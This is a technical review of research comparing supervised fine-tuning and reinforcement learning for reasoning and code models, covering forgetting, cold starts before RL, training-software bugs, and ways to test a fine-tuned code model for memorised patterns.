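In their survey, Yu and colleagues make the related criticism that probability alone can't separate a hard reasoning step from noise. Some newer methods therefore also measure how widely the model spreads its probability across possible tokens. A token may be unlikely because the model puts most of its probability on another token, or because many continuations are plausible. The model is clearly wrong only in the first case. The survey also lists methods that train only on the tokens with the highest loss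 and others that train only on the most probable ones, so researchers don't even agree on which tokens should count for more.

### Answers the model would not have written

Suppose a model solves the even-numbers problem with a loop in 50% of its attempts and with the one-line sum in 10%, and fails in the other 40%. Training that removes the failures but keeps the ratio of loops to one-line sums would raise the loop to 83% and the one-line sum to 17%. Training the model to always write the one-line sum would produce the same test score but change the model much more.

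KL divergence measures this change. Here it is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). It is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 in the first case and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful model closest to the starting one by this measure. SFT moves the model toward the reference answers, even if another successful model is closer to the starting one.

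One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), and then tested skills the model already had, including programming on HumanEval. At similar scores on the new task, RL preserved the earlier skills much better than SFT, even though the RL runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

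To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They trained the network further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes. SFT caused less forgetting than RL when they chose the correct labels that required the smallest change, but more when they chose correct labels arbitrarily. In a separate check, SFT on an RL-trained model's answers matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the SFT loss.

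Unlike SFT, RL also learns from wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. In the science task, training only on the model's current correct answers preserved older skills about as well as GRPO. A method that used fixed examples of both right and wrong answers did about as badly as SFT.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25.5 points on the Countdown number game after SFT on answers from a larger Llama model, but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. It gained 60.4 points with GRPO and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most experiments.

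Chen and colleagues also found that the timing of the samples mattered. SFT caused severe forgetting when the model had written the correct answers before training began, but little or none when it wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. This counts against the simplest version of the distance explanation. In Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, keeping only a model's correct answers gives the successful distribution closest to the model's own, so the initial answers should have been nearly ideal training data. A likely reason for the forgetting is that the dataset held at most five answers per problem, and repeated training on so few samples makes those answers too probable.

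The two groups also disagree about how well distance predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues report that a curve based on KL divergence accounts for 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct moved less when trained on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions than on another model's answers (3.0 against 9.2), yet it lost more on other tasks (14.0 points against 11.9). Their correlation may be weaker because it combines tasks whose KL values are on very different scales.

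Forgetting can lead a model to rely on surface patterns, though the two are different. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, for example, further SFT nearly destroyed the model's ability to follow a changed rule. Training on the model's own answers might have preserved that ability. But staying close to the starting model can't correct a habit the model already has, such as GPT-4o's tendency to give the original program's output for a mutated version.

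### Problems that are too hard

Because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. In effect, GRPO trains it only on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explains why GRPO generalizes better than SFT.

The researchers used models that read both images and text. Each model answered every training question eight times, and they called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equally large sets of easy, medium and hard questions. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the object in a picture.

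| Training questions | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Unusual photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Hard and medium questions helped equally on ordinary photographs, but the hard ones did serious damage on the other two tests. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues removed only the hard questions from the full training set. Average accuracy on four out-of-distribution tests was 57.6% after ordinary SFT, 59.5% after GRPO and 61.1% after SFT without the hard questions. (The paper prints 62.1% for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1%.)

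Most of that advantage over GRPO came from naming objects. With the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than either form of filtered SFT at locating an object from a description. Filtering out hard questions also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary photographs from 93.7% to 91.4%.

Hard questions produced larger gradients throughout training. This fits Wu and colleagues' account, because the reference answer to a problem the model can't solve will usually contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Such an answer is also very different from what the model would write, so the first three explanations in the table may partly describe the same thing. Wu and colleagues come closest to separating any of them, by comparing two losses on two sources of answers.

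For code, OpenAI had already applied a similar filter when it dropped the training problems that Codex couldn't solve in 100 attempts. It didn't report results with those problems included. Removing such problems may protect a model's existing skills, but they are also the ones that could teach it the most.

### The structure of a reasoning trace

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested what a model copies from reasoning traces. They corrupted 4,618 traces for mathematics problems in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. When they shuffled, deleted or replaced steps, they left the written solution at the end of each trace intact.

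| Training traces | Average on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

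(The paper gives the starting model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters much more than content. The wrong answers did little harm. Most of the 3.2-point loss came from AIME24, where the score fell by ten points, or three of the 30 problems.

The collapse with fully random digits shows that content still matters. Replacing 70% of the digits may have been harmless because the model could still learn that the correct digit was the most probable one. If each replacement is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the traces contain no information about which is right.

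The experiments with damaged structure give clearer examples of surface imitation. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, but scored slightly lower on average.

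Li and colleagues applied this damage only to mathematics traces, and traces about code might tolerate less of it.

### Easier traces, worse results

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that the traces models learned to predict more accurately were worse to train on, contrary to what developers might expect. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, kept only traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned four models on each set.

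The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. Yet all four models scored higher on average after training on the gpt-oss traces than after training on the DeepSeek traces. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 76.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.5% after the DeepSeek traces, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5%, compared with 29.5%. Longer training and more space for answers didn't close the gap.

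Some text is more predictable, so a model can reach a lower loss on it without having learned more. The DeepSeek traces contained more routine tokens, such as the steps of a simple calculation, which lowered the average loss. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, the losses were closer: 1.53 for DeepSeek and 1.78 for gpt-oss.

DeepSeek and gpt-oss also searched for solutions differently in their traces. An automatic classifier labelled 33% of DeepSeek's steps as proposals of a new approach, compared with 23% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek also more often made several proposals in a row without following up on any of them, and fine-tuned models picked up the same habit.

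To test whether this caused the lower scores, Li and colleagues trained on only the half of the DeepSeek traces with the lowest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "another". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces also lowered the average, so shorter text doesn't explain the gain. But Qwen3-8B scored 62.7% when trained on the gpt-oss traces, so the filter closed only about 40% of the gap, and something else about the traces must account for the rest.

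The result is also evidence that generalisation depends on more than a trace's distance from the model's own answers. After training, the models could predict the DeepSeek traces more easily, yet they learned less from them. A trace can be easy to imitate because it repeats familiar steps that contribute nothing to the solution.

### Rules that the examples leave out

A worked solution usually shows how a rule is used but not when it applies. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* that SFT on such solutions encourages a model to connect words in the problem with steps in the answer.

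The models made two recurring errors. In one, the model applies a rule without checking its conditions. When asked whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to a triangle, models leaned towards "yes" if the question contained the words "right angle", even if the stated angle was not 90 degrees. In the other, the model applies a rule to the wrong object. For example, it knows that a tangent creates a right angle but picks the wrong angle in the figure. Ordinary SFT made the second error more common.

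Their alternative, Theorem-SFT, replaces the worked solutions with descriptions of the theorems behind them. Each description gives the conditions for using the theorem, matches its general terms to particular objects, shows how to draw the conclusion and includes counterexamples. Further examples show how to combine two to five theorems. The table compares accuracy on MATH-500 and on the geometry test GeoQA.

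| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GeoQA | 36.0% | 34.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GeoQA | 49.5% | 38.8% | 66.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 20.3 points on GeoQA comes from a version that changed only some of the largest model's layers and scored 69.7%.

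The gains are large for four of the five models, but the comparison changes several things at once. The new examples state conditions, name theorems, include counterexamples and no longer contain complete solutions. In the paper's sample answers, models write much less after ordinary SFT than before it, so part of Theorem-SFT's advantage may come from not teaching models to skip steps. Training on the same descriptions without the conditions and counterexamples would show whether those parts matter.

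One of the paper's successful examples also casts doubt on how well the model had learned to apply rules. Asked to solve (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, the Theorem-SFT model gives the correct roots, 3, 5 and 7. But it expands the right-hand side incorrectly, and 5 is not a root of the equation it then writes down. It factors that equation as if it were the correct one. The model may have recalled or guessed the answer, and a score based only on final answers wouldn't show this.

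The same format would suit programming, where many methods depend on conditions that worked solutions don't state. Binary search, for instance, works only on a sorted list. A training example could state this condition, identify which argument is the list and which is the target, and show how the search fails on an unsorted list. Peng and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is unknown whether such examples would help a model detect when the usual solution no longer works for a familiar-looking problem.

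## When does a small supervised stage help the reinforcement learning that follows?

Developers often follow SFT with RL, so it also matters how well a fine-tuned model can keep learning. A cold start is a small SFT stage meant to prepare a model for RL. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL failed both without any SFT and after too much of it. Other studies have investigated how much SFT is enough and what it should contain. Many used mathematics, but two used code.

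### Why RL needs some successes

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns only when some succeed and others fail. For eight independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is pass@8. Subtracting the chance that all eight succeed gives the chance that the group is useful:

chance of both successes and failures = 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

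| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight | Both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 57% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 8% |

At a 1% success rate, a model that makes eight attempts at each of 64 problems gets about five problems to learn from, and some 470 of its 512 attempts are wasted. Making 64 attempts per problem would raise the chance of at least one success on a given problem from 8% to 47%, but would take eight times the sampling compute. Developers can also begin with easier problems.

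Two models can have the same average success rate even though GRPO can improve only one of them. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, about a third of its groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. If a model always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest, none of its groups contain both, so GRPO can't improve it.

### What a cold start supplies

To earn a reward, an attempt must be correct and in a format the checker can read. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, but only 2% of its attempts have the program in the place the checker reads. If correctness and placement are independent, 0.8% of attempts earn a reward, and only 6% of groups of eight attempts contain a rewarded one.

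Suppose a short SFT stage raises correct formatting to 95% but damages the model's problem solving, so it finds a solution in only 30% of attempts. The reward rate rises to 28.5%, and 93% of groups contain at least one success. RL can then improve the model's problem solving, even though SFT made it worse.

Formatting is harder for agents, which have to call tools with exact names and arguments over many turns. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of how agents choose between tools, compares GRPO with and without SFT first. When GRPO started directly from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward soon fell to nearly zero and stayed there. The model struggled to write valid tool calls and keep a long interaction coherent. When GRPO followed SFT, the reward rose steadily.

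That model had already learned to reason at length, so it probably had more to learn about the environment's conventions than about reasoning. Similarly, a coding agent must issue valid commands to open files, edit them and run tests before it can receive any reward from unit tests.

### A better SFT score can be a worse start

If a cold start only has to prepare a model for RL, the model's test score before RL may be a poor measure of how well the cold start worked. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. They measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after RL.

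For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL (a correlation of about 0.66). A higher SFT score usually went with a higher score after RL, but choosing a checkpoint by its SFT score often meant choosing the wrong one.

Repeating examples during SFT was one reason a higher score before RL could be followed by a lower one after it. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct scored higher after eight epochs of SFT than after two, but lower after RL. SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score well above its starting point, yet more SFT led to a worse result after RL. The choice of examples had a similar effect. Training Mistral on the shortest examples raised its score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a lower score after RL.

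Some repetition can still help. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that returning to the same examples helps, at least for the first few passes.

Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. One was the loss on held-out SFT examples, which eventually rose sharply in models trained for many epochs, even while their test scores were still improving. The other was pass@64. To test each predictor, they fitted a line to half the models and used it to predict the post-RL scores of the other half.

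| Predictor, measured after SFT | Rank correlation, Llama | Rank correlation, Mistral | Variation explained, Llama | Variation explained, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 57% | 29% |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | 88% | 79% |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 87% | 57% |

(The 57% for Llama comes from this prediction test and the 43% from a single line fitted to the models' scores.)

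Validation loss and pass@64 both ranked the models better than pass@1 did. The evidence that they predict the actual score is weaker for Mistral, where the reported error is 26 percentage points for validation loss and 32 for pass@64.

Validation loss is useful only for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Across different SFT datasets, pass@64 had rank correlations with performance after reinforcement learning of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with about 0.70 for pass@1.

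Pass@64 works because RL can reinforce only solutions that the model sometimes finds, and pass@64 measures how many problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts. Heavy repetition probably makes the model converge on one way of answering each problem, which can raise pass@1 but leave fewer alternatives for RL to reinforce.

However, Kang and colleagues measured pass@64 on the same seven benchmarks as the final score, so it may predict less well for new kinds of problems. They also repeated each RL run at least four times, evaluated several checkpoints from it and reported the best result, which favours settings with more variable results. All their tests were mathematical. For code, weak unit tests could inflate pass@64, because a problem counts as solved if even one wrong program out of 64 passes.

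### When to switch from SFT to RL

Researchers disagree about how much SFT should come before RL. According to Kang and colleagues, DeepSeek holds that RL needs an initial SFT stage, while Meta warns in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT may constrain RL. In their survey, Yu and colleagues conclude that the benefit is conditional. They cite work on models that process images, where SFT helped RL mainly when the base model was weak and could do harm when it was strong.

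The clearest support for stopping SFT early comes from *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025). The researchers trained agents to navigate between screens, starting RL from checkpoints that had gone through one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch checkpoint began with a lower reward but learned faster and levelled off at the highest reward of the five. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety in what the early checkpoints tried.

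Changing the SFT method can have a similar effect. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a form of SFT that limits how far each update can move the model. In mathematics, models trained this way began RL with higher entropy, meaning they spread probability over more possible tokens. They improved slowly at first but finished ahead of models given ordinary SFT.

Yu and colleagues also cite *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as evidence for early checkpoints. But Ding and colleagues emphasize the amount of data in their summary. They reject the idea that "less is more" and conclude that the number of SFT examples mainly determines how good the model can become after RL, while harder examples multiply the benefit. They also recommend choosing the SFT data on which training reaches the lowest validation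 loss. Their largest dataset, with about 889,000 examples, was not a small supervised stage.

SFT can use many examples and still stop early by training on each one only once or twice. The harm in Kang and colleagues' study came from repeating examples many times. For mathematics, the evidence favours an SFT stage that makes a few passes through a broad set of examples rather than many passes through a narrow one. It is less clear how broad the set needs to be for code.

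### When a cold start does harm

A model that already succeeds often doesn't need a cold start to supply its first success. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to work out how the pieces of a cut-up photograph fit together. If the photograph is in two pieces, the model chooses between two positions, so it can succeed half the time by guessing. Almost every group of eight attempts then contains both successes and failures.

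The table shows how well two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B did on four other visual tests after training on the puzzles. One version had to reason before answering, and the other gave only an answer.

| Training on puzzles | With reasoning | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 69.6% |
| SFT | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| RL | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| SFT, then RL | 58.9% | 69.9% |

The model learned the answer format quickly during RL, so it didn't need SFT for that either. In the answer-only version, RL without the SFT cold start scored 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points higher on the two tests with at least 2,000 questions, so the cold start probably did harm performance. But in the version with reasoning, the largest difference came from a test based on only 200 images.

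A likely explanation is that SFT made the model too good at the puzzles. If it raised the success rate to 99%, only 8% of groups would still contain a failure, leaving the model little to learn from RL. The model would then keep the effects of SFT, including weaker performance on other tasks. This fits the answer-only results, where RL after SFT added less than half a point. The paper doesn't report puzzle scores after SFT, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

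Sun (2026), in *SignalReasoner*, found that a cold start mostly helped by somewhat reducing the amount of RL needed. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B on graduate-level mathematics for wireless communication and tested it on 800 problems. Besides GRPO, it used GSPO and GMPO, two variants designed to make training more stable.

| Starting point | Before RL | After GRPO | After GSPO | After GMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
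| Base model | 12.4% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| After SFT on 3,542 examples | 28.8% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 39.1% |

SFT gave the model a 16-point lead before RL. After RL, the lead was gone in one case and at most 4.5 points in the others. Even 4.5 points is slightly less than twice the standard error of the difference, if we treat the two scores as independent. SFT may have helped, but by far less than 16 points.

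### Two software bugs that made SFT look weak

Several researchers have reported that a single stage mixing imitation and RL worked better than SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that many of these comparisons relied on faulty SFT results.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, developers often split a batch into smaller parts and add up the gradients from all the parts before updating the model. When DeepSpeed ran the update on the CPU, it used only the gradient from the first part. If a batch of 64 examples was split into eight equal parts, the model learned from only eight examples. The bug entered the library in September 2024 and could affect several popular fine-tuning programs built on it.

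The other bug gave tokens the wrong weights. Some programs averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged the results. If one part has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the smaller part counts nine times as much.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Fixing both bugs raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%, close to the 53.8% from a separate implementation. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4%. The learning rate and other settings could matter as much as the bugs. With settings copied from one of the earlier studies, the model averaged only 48.3% on bug-free software.

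The table compares correctly implemented SFT with the best published result from the five mixed methods. The comparison covers six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five of them for Llama.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixed method | 53.2% | 21.5% |
| SFT only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 43.7% |

A supervised stage can help a lot when a model lacks the necessary skill, as the Llama results show. After SFT, Llama began RL with a reward of about 60%, while the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves started near zero and never passed 30%. Llama had much less mathematics in its pretraining than Qwen, so they argue that SFT supplied the missing knowledge. A short stage that taught only the answer format would probably not have been enough.

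RL also seems to have fixed a weakness that SFT left in the Qwen model. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 24.6% after SFT, about the same as random guessing among four options, and 40.6% after RL on mathematics. SFT had taught it to write very long answers, which may have reached the 8,192-token limit on many questions. During RL, its answers to the training problems shortened from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700.

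The study supports SFT followed by RL over the mixed methods. It does not show that SFT was necessary, because the team didn't run RL alone. It also leaves open whether a mixed method would help if it started from a good SFT checkpoint. The bugs could have affected other studies that found SFT weak, depending on which software and settings those studies used.

### An early experiment with chained functions

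In 2024, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance studied supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on code, using problems they built to avoid contamination. They wrote 100 simple Python functions and chained two, three or four of them to make harder problems. For example, one function could keep the even numbers in a list and the next could add them up.

The 100 simple functions were divided into three groups, each with its own set of chained problems. The model trained on chains from two groups and was tested on 1,000 chains from the third. The SFT data included all 100 functions, so the model had seen every function in the test problems but not how they were chained together.

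| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | New chained problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT on the simple functions and 50 chained problems | 54.7% |
| The same SFT, then RL on chains from the first group | 72.5% |
| The same SFT, then RL on chains from the second group | 77.5% |

After SFT on the simple functions and just 50 chained examples, the model could combine functions more than half the time. SFT on the simple functions alone, or on 5,000 chained problems alone, worked poorly. RL then raised the score by 18 to 23 points without using any function from the test group, so it must have improved how the model combined functions it already knew.

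Chen and colleagues say that RL improved generalisation even when it used the same prompts as SFT. But the SFT mixture contained only 50 of the first group's 5,000 chained problems. If RL used the whole set, as the description suggests, 99% of its prompts were new to the model.

The SFT stage also tied what the model knew to the wording of the examples. The original prompts were in Chinese. When the team translated the prompts for the simple functions into English but kept the test in Chinese, the score after SFT fell from 54.7% to 12.6%. Adding examples of translation in both directions raised it to 23.5%. The code the model had to learn was the same in both cases, although the model may have known little English.

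RL scored higher on the chained problems with a supervised cold start than without one, but the fine-tuned model did poorly on HumanEval and MBPP. RL without SFT preserved the model's performance on both benchmarks. A supervised stage can therefore help with the target task while harming general programming ability, especially when the examples are as narrow as these.

### The same programs in eight languages

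A broader set of examples might keep the benefit without the narrowness. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking whether RL in one programming language improves a model's work in another.

With an ordinary model, it mostly didn't. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL on programming contest problems in one language and tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. RL in the tested language brought steady improvement. RL in a different language brought little, averaged over ten languages, and sometimes made the model worse. The even-numbers function shows why this is disappointing. In Go, it looks like this:

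```go
func sumEven(nums []int) int {
    total := 0
    for _, n := range nums {
        if n%2 == 0 {
            total += n
        }
    }
    return total
}
```

The method is the same in Go as in Python, so a programmer who learned it in Python would need only the new syntax to write it in Go.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model needed a different supervised stage. They took 3,111 contest problems, mostly with Python solutions, and had a larger model, Llama-4-Maverick, translate the solutions into other languages. They kept only translations that passed the original tests. They then mixed 142,000 of these programs with a large general set of instructions and answers that contained no code.

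They compared three versions of the mixture, all with the same 3,111 problems and the same number of programs. None contained any Go, PHP or Ruby.

| Version | Languages | How each problem appears |
|---|---|---|
| Single language | C++ or Python, matching the later RL | About 46 programs in that language |
| Non-parallel | Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua | About 46 programs in one of the eight |
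| Parallel | The same eight | About six programs in each of the eight |

The non-parallel version is the control. If exposure to several languages were all that mattered, it should do as well as the parallel one.

After SFT, each model went through RL in C++ or Python. The two RL tasks were writing programs and code validation, which meant judging whether someone else's program solved a problem. The researchers then tested the models in Go, PHP and Ruby.

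The parallel version transferred best overall. When RL was in C++, it wrote the best programs in the new languages throughout RL, and the non-parallel version did better than the single-language version. The results for code validation were similar. The gains did not reduce performance in the language used for RL. The paper's plots average over Go, PHP and Ruby, so they don't show whether all three benefited equally.

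On the other languages in the SFT mixture, a model trained with parallel SFT and then RL in Python even outperformed one trained with both SFT and RL in the language being tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may learn more effectively in a language they are already good at. This comparison matters less for the main question because parallel SFT had already trained the first model on those languages.

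The control is good but not perfect, because the parallel mixture contains solutions to all 3,111 problems in every language, while the non-parallel mixture covers only about 390 problems per language. A model trained on the parallel mixture before RL in C++ has therefore seen C++ solutions to about eight times as many problems. Some of the parallel mixture's advantage could come from these extra C++ problems and not from seeing the same problem solved in several languages. Separating the two effects would take about eight times as many problems for the non-parallel mixture.

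The researchers also gave each model 312 programs in Go, PHP and Ruby, and checked whether the model's internal representation of each program was closer to that of its translation than to that of any other program. Parallel SFT gave the best matches, especially in the middle layers. This fits the idea that the model had learned to represent both what a program does and how it looks.

It is still a fairly easy test of understanding. The 312 programs solve different problems, so a model could match many translations by their general topic. Telling `n % 2 == 0` from `n % 2 != 0` across languages would be harder, and the study did not include semantic rewrites.

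Developers can often avoid the transfer problem when training models to write programs. Contest tests check only input and output, so developers can ask for Go programs during RL and run them against the tests. Code validation, however, needs existing programs in each language, and these are scarce for many languages. The results also come from one model with 8 billion parameters that does not write long reasoning traces, so they may not carry over to current coding models.

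### Can a stage that teaches mostly form be a good start?

*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for a cold start that teaches little beyond form. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that stores lessons from earlier attempts and adapts them to new situations. The cold start was mainly meant to teach the required format, and for each of two environments it used 200 example interactions and 200 examples of how to summarise an interaction.

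| Success rate | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| After cold start | 7.6% | 17.6% |
| After cold start and RL | 85.2% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO, no stored lessons | 76.4% | 66.1% |

On the household tasks, the cold start halved the success rate, and the model failed every test task that involved cleaning or cooling an object. After RL, it completed 97% of the cleaning tasks and 71% of the cooling tasks. The score before RL would have been a reason to reject the cold start. But if the tasks are equally hard, an average success rate of 7.6% means that nearly half of all groups of eight attempts still contain a success.

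The experiment doesn't show how much the cold start contributed, because it didn't test the full system without it. Ordinary GRPO also reached 76.4% on the household tasks, so the model could learn most of the task without stored lessons. The result does show that a model can score poorly after a format-only stage and still score well after RL.

A small supervised stage helps when the model can already solve some of the problems but can't yet present its answers in a way that earns a reward. It is not enough for a model like Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, which needed many worked solutions first. If the model already earns a reward on some attempts but not others, the stage adds little and may narrow what the model tries.

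For code, the supervised examples should also vary in style and language. If they all show one style of solution in one language, the model's skill may become tied to that style, as ByteDance's translated prompts and Llama's poor transfer between languages both suggest. Even with varied examples, RL will remove a surface habit only if the habit lowers the model's reward. If every training problem about even numbers asks for their sum, a model that always returns the memorized sum program will pass every test. That habit would fail if the RL problems included semantic rewrites, which change what a problem asks for, but none of these studies tried this.

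## How should someone test their own fine-tuned code model?

The published results depend on the base model, the training examples and the length of training, so a developer can't look up what SFT did to a new model. But a small team can measure it by combining the tests described so far. The steps below are for function-sized problems with unit tests.

### Which models to compare

The team should test the base model and at least three SFT checkpoints: an early one, the one with the lowest loss on separate validation problems, and a much later one. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B. Between the second and third checkpoints, the model solved four more held-out tasks, raising its score from 40.8% to 42.5%, but its HMI also rose from 0.19 to 0.22. A team that kept only the highest-scoring checkpoint would have missed this trade-off.

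The RL copy should start from the same base model as the SFT copy and use the same training problems. If the base model never earns a reward, both copies should first get the same brief supervised fine-tuning (a cold start). To give SFT as many correct answers as RL, the team can train another SFT copy on the correct programs that the RL run already generated and tested.

For teams that plan to run RL after SFT, Kang and colleagues suggest saving computing time by ruling out any SFT checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher validation loss than another.

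### Hold out problems by source and date

Randomly splitting one benchmark into training and test problems makes the test too easy. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on half of MBPP. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on that half and by 9 on the other half, but fine-tuning on part of a benchmark mostly didn't help on related benchmarks. Some of the gain on held-out problems therefore came from learning patterns specific to one benchmark. Testing on a different benchmark or contest site avoids this. With company code, the team can hold out whole repositories.

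The test problems should also be newer than the base model's training data. Searching that data for copied text isn't enough, because the same task may appear in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such match in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP problem. Together, the standard filters they tried removed only 0.6% of the matches for MBPP and 11% of those for Codeforces, a contest site.

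### Write three variants of each problem

Each held-out problem needs a rewording, a semantic rewrite and an output-prediction question. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved one of Zhang and colleagues' MBPP+ problems, which involves writing a number in binary, but failed the semantic rewrite.

| Version | Task | Correct answer for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Convert a number to binary | `110` |
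| Rewording | "Write the number in base two" | `110` |
| Semantic rewrite | Give the binary digits in reverse order | `011` |
| Output prediction | What does `bin(n)[2:][::-1]` return? | `011` |

A language model can draft the variants. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 for semantic rewrites and told it to add no `if` statements, keep the same inputs and rename the function if the old name would be misleading.

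The new reference solution must pass the new tests, and the old one must fail them. That rules out inputs such as 5, whose binary form, `101`, reads the same in both directions. The output-prediction question also needs an input for which the two programs give different outputs, so that an answer of `110` in the last row suggests the model followed the original program. The team should also ask the same question about the original program to see how well the model predicts outputs when nothing has changed.

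It's worth testing the whole setup before using it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check that compares two sets of answers from the same model, so any apparent difference must be noise. The team can also train a throwaway copy of the model for dozens of epochs on some of the test problems. If the setup can't detect recall of those problems in that copy, it won't detect a subtler case.

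### Score rewrites of solved problems

The team should score each model only on rewrites of problems it has solved, as in the per-problem version of the HMI. This selection can mislead in two ways.

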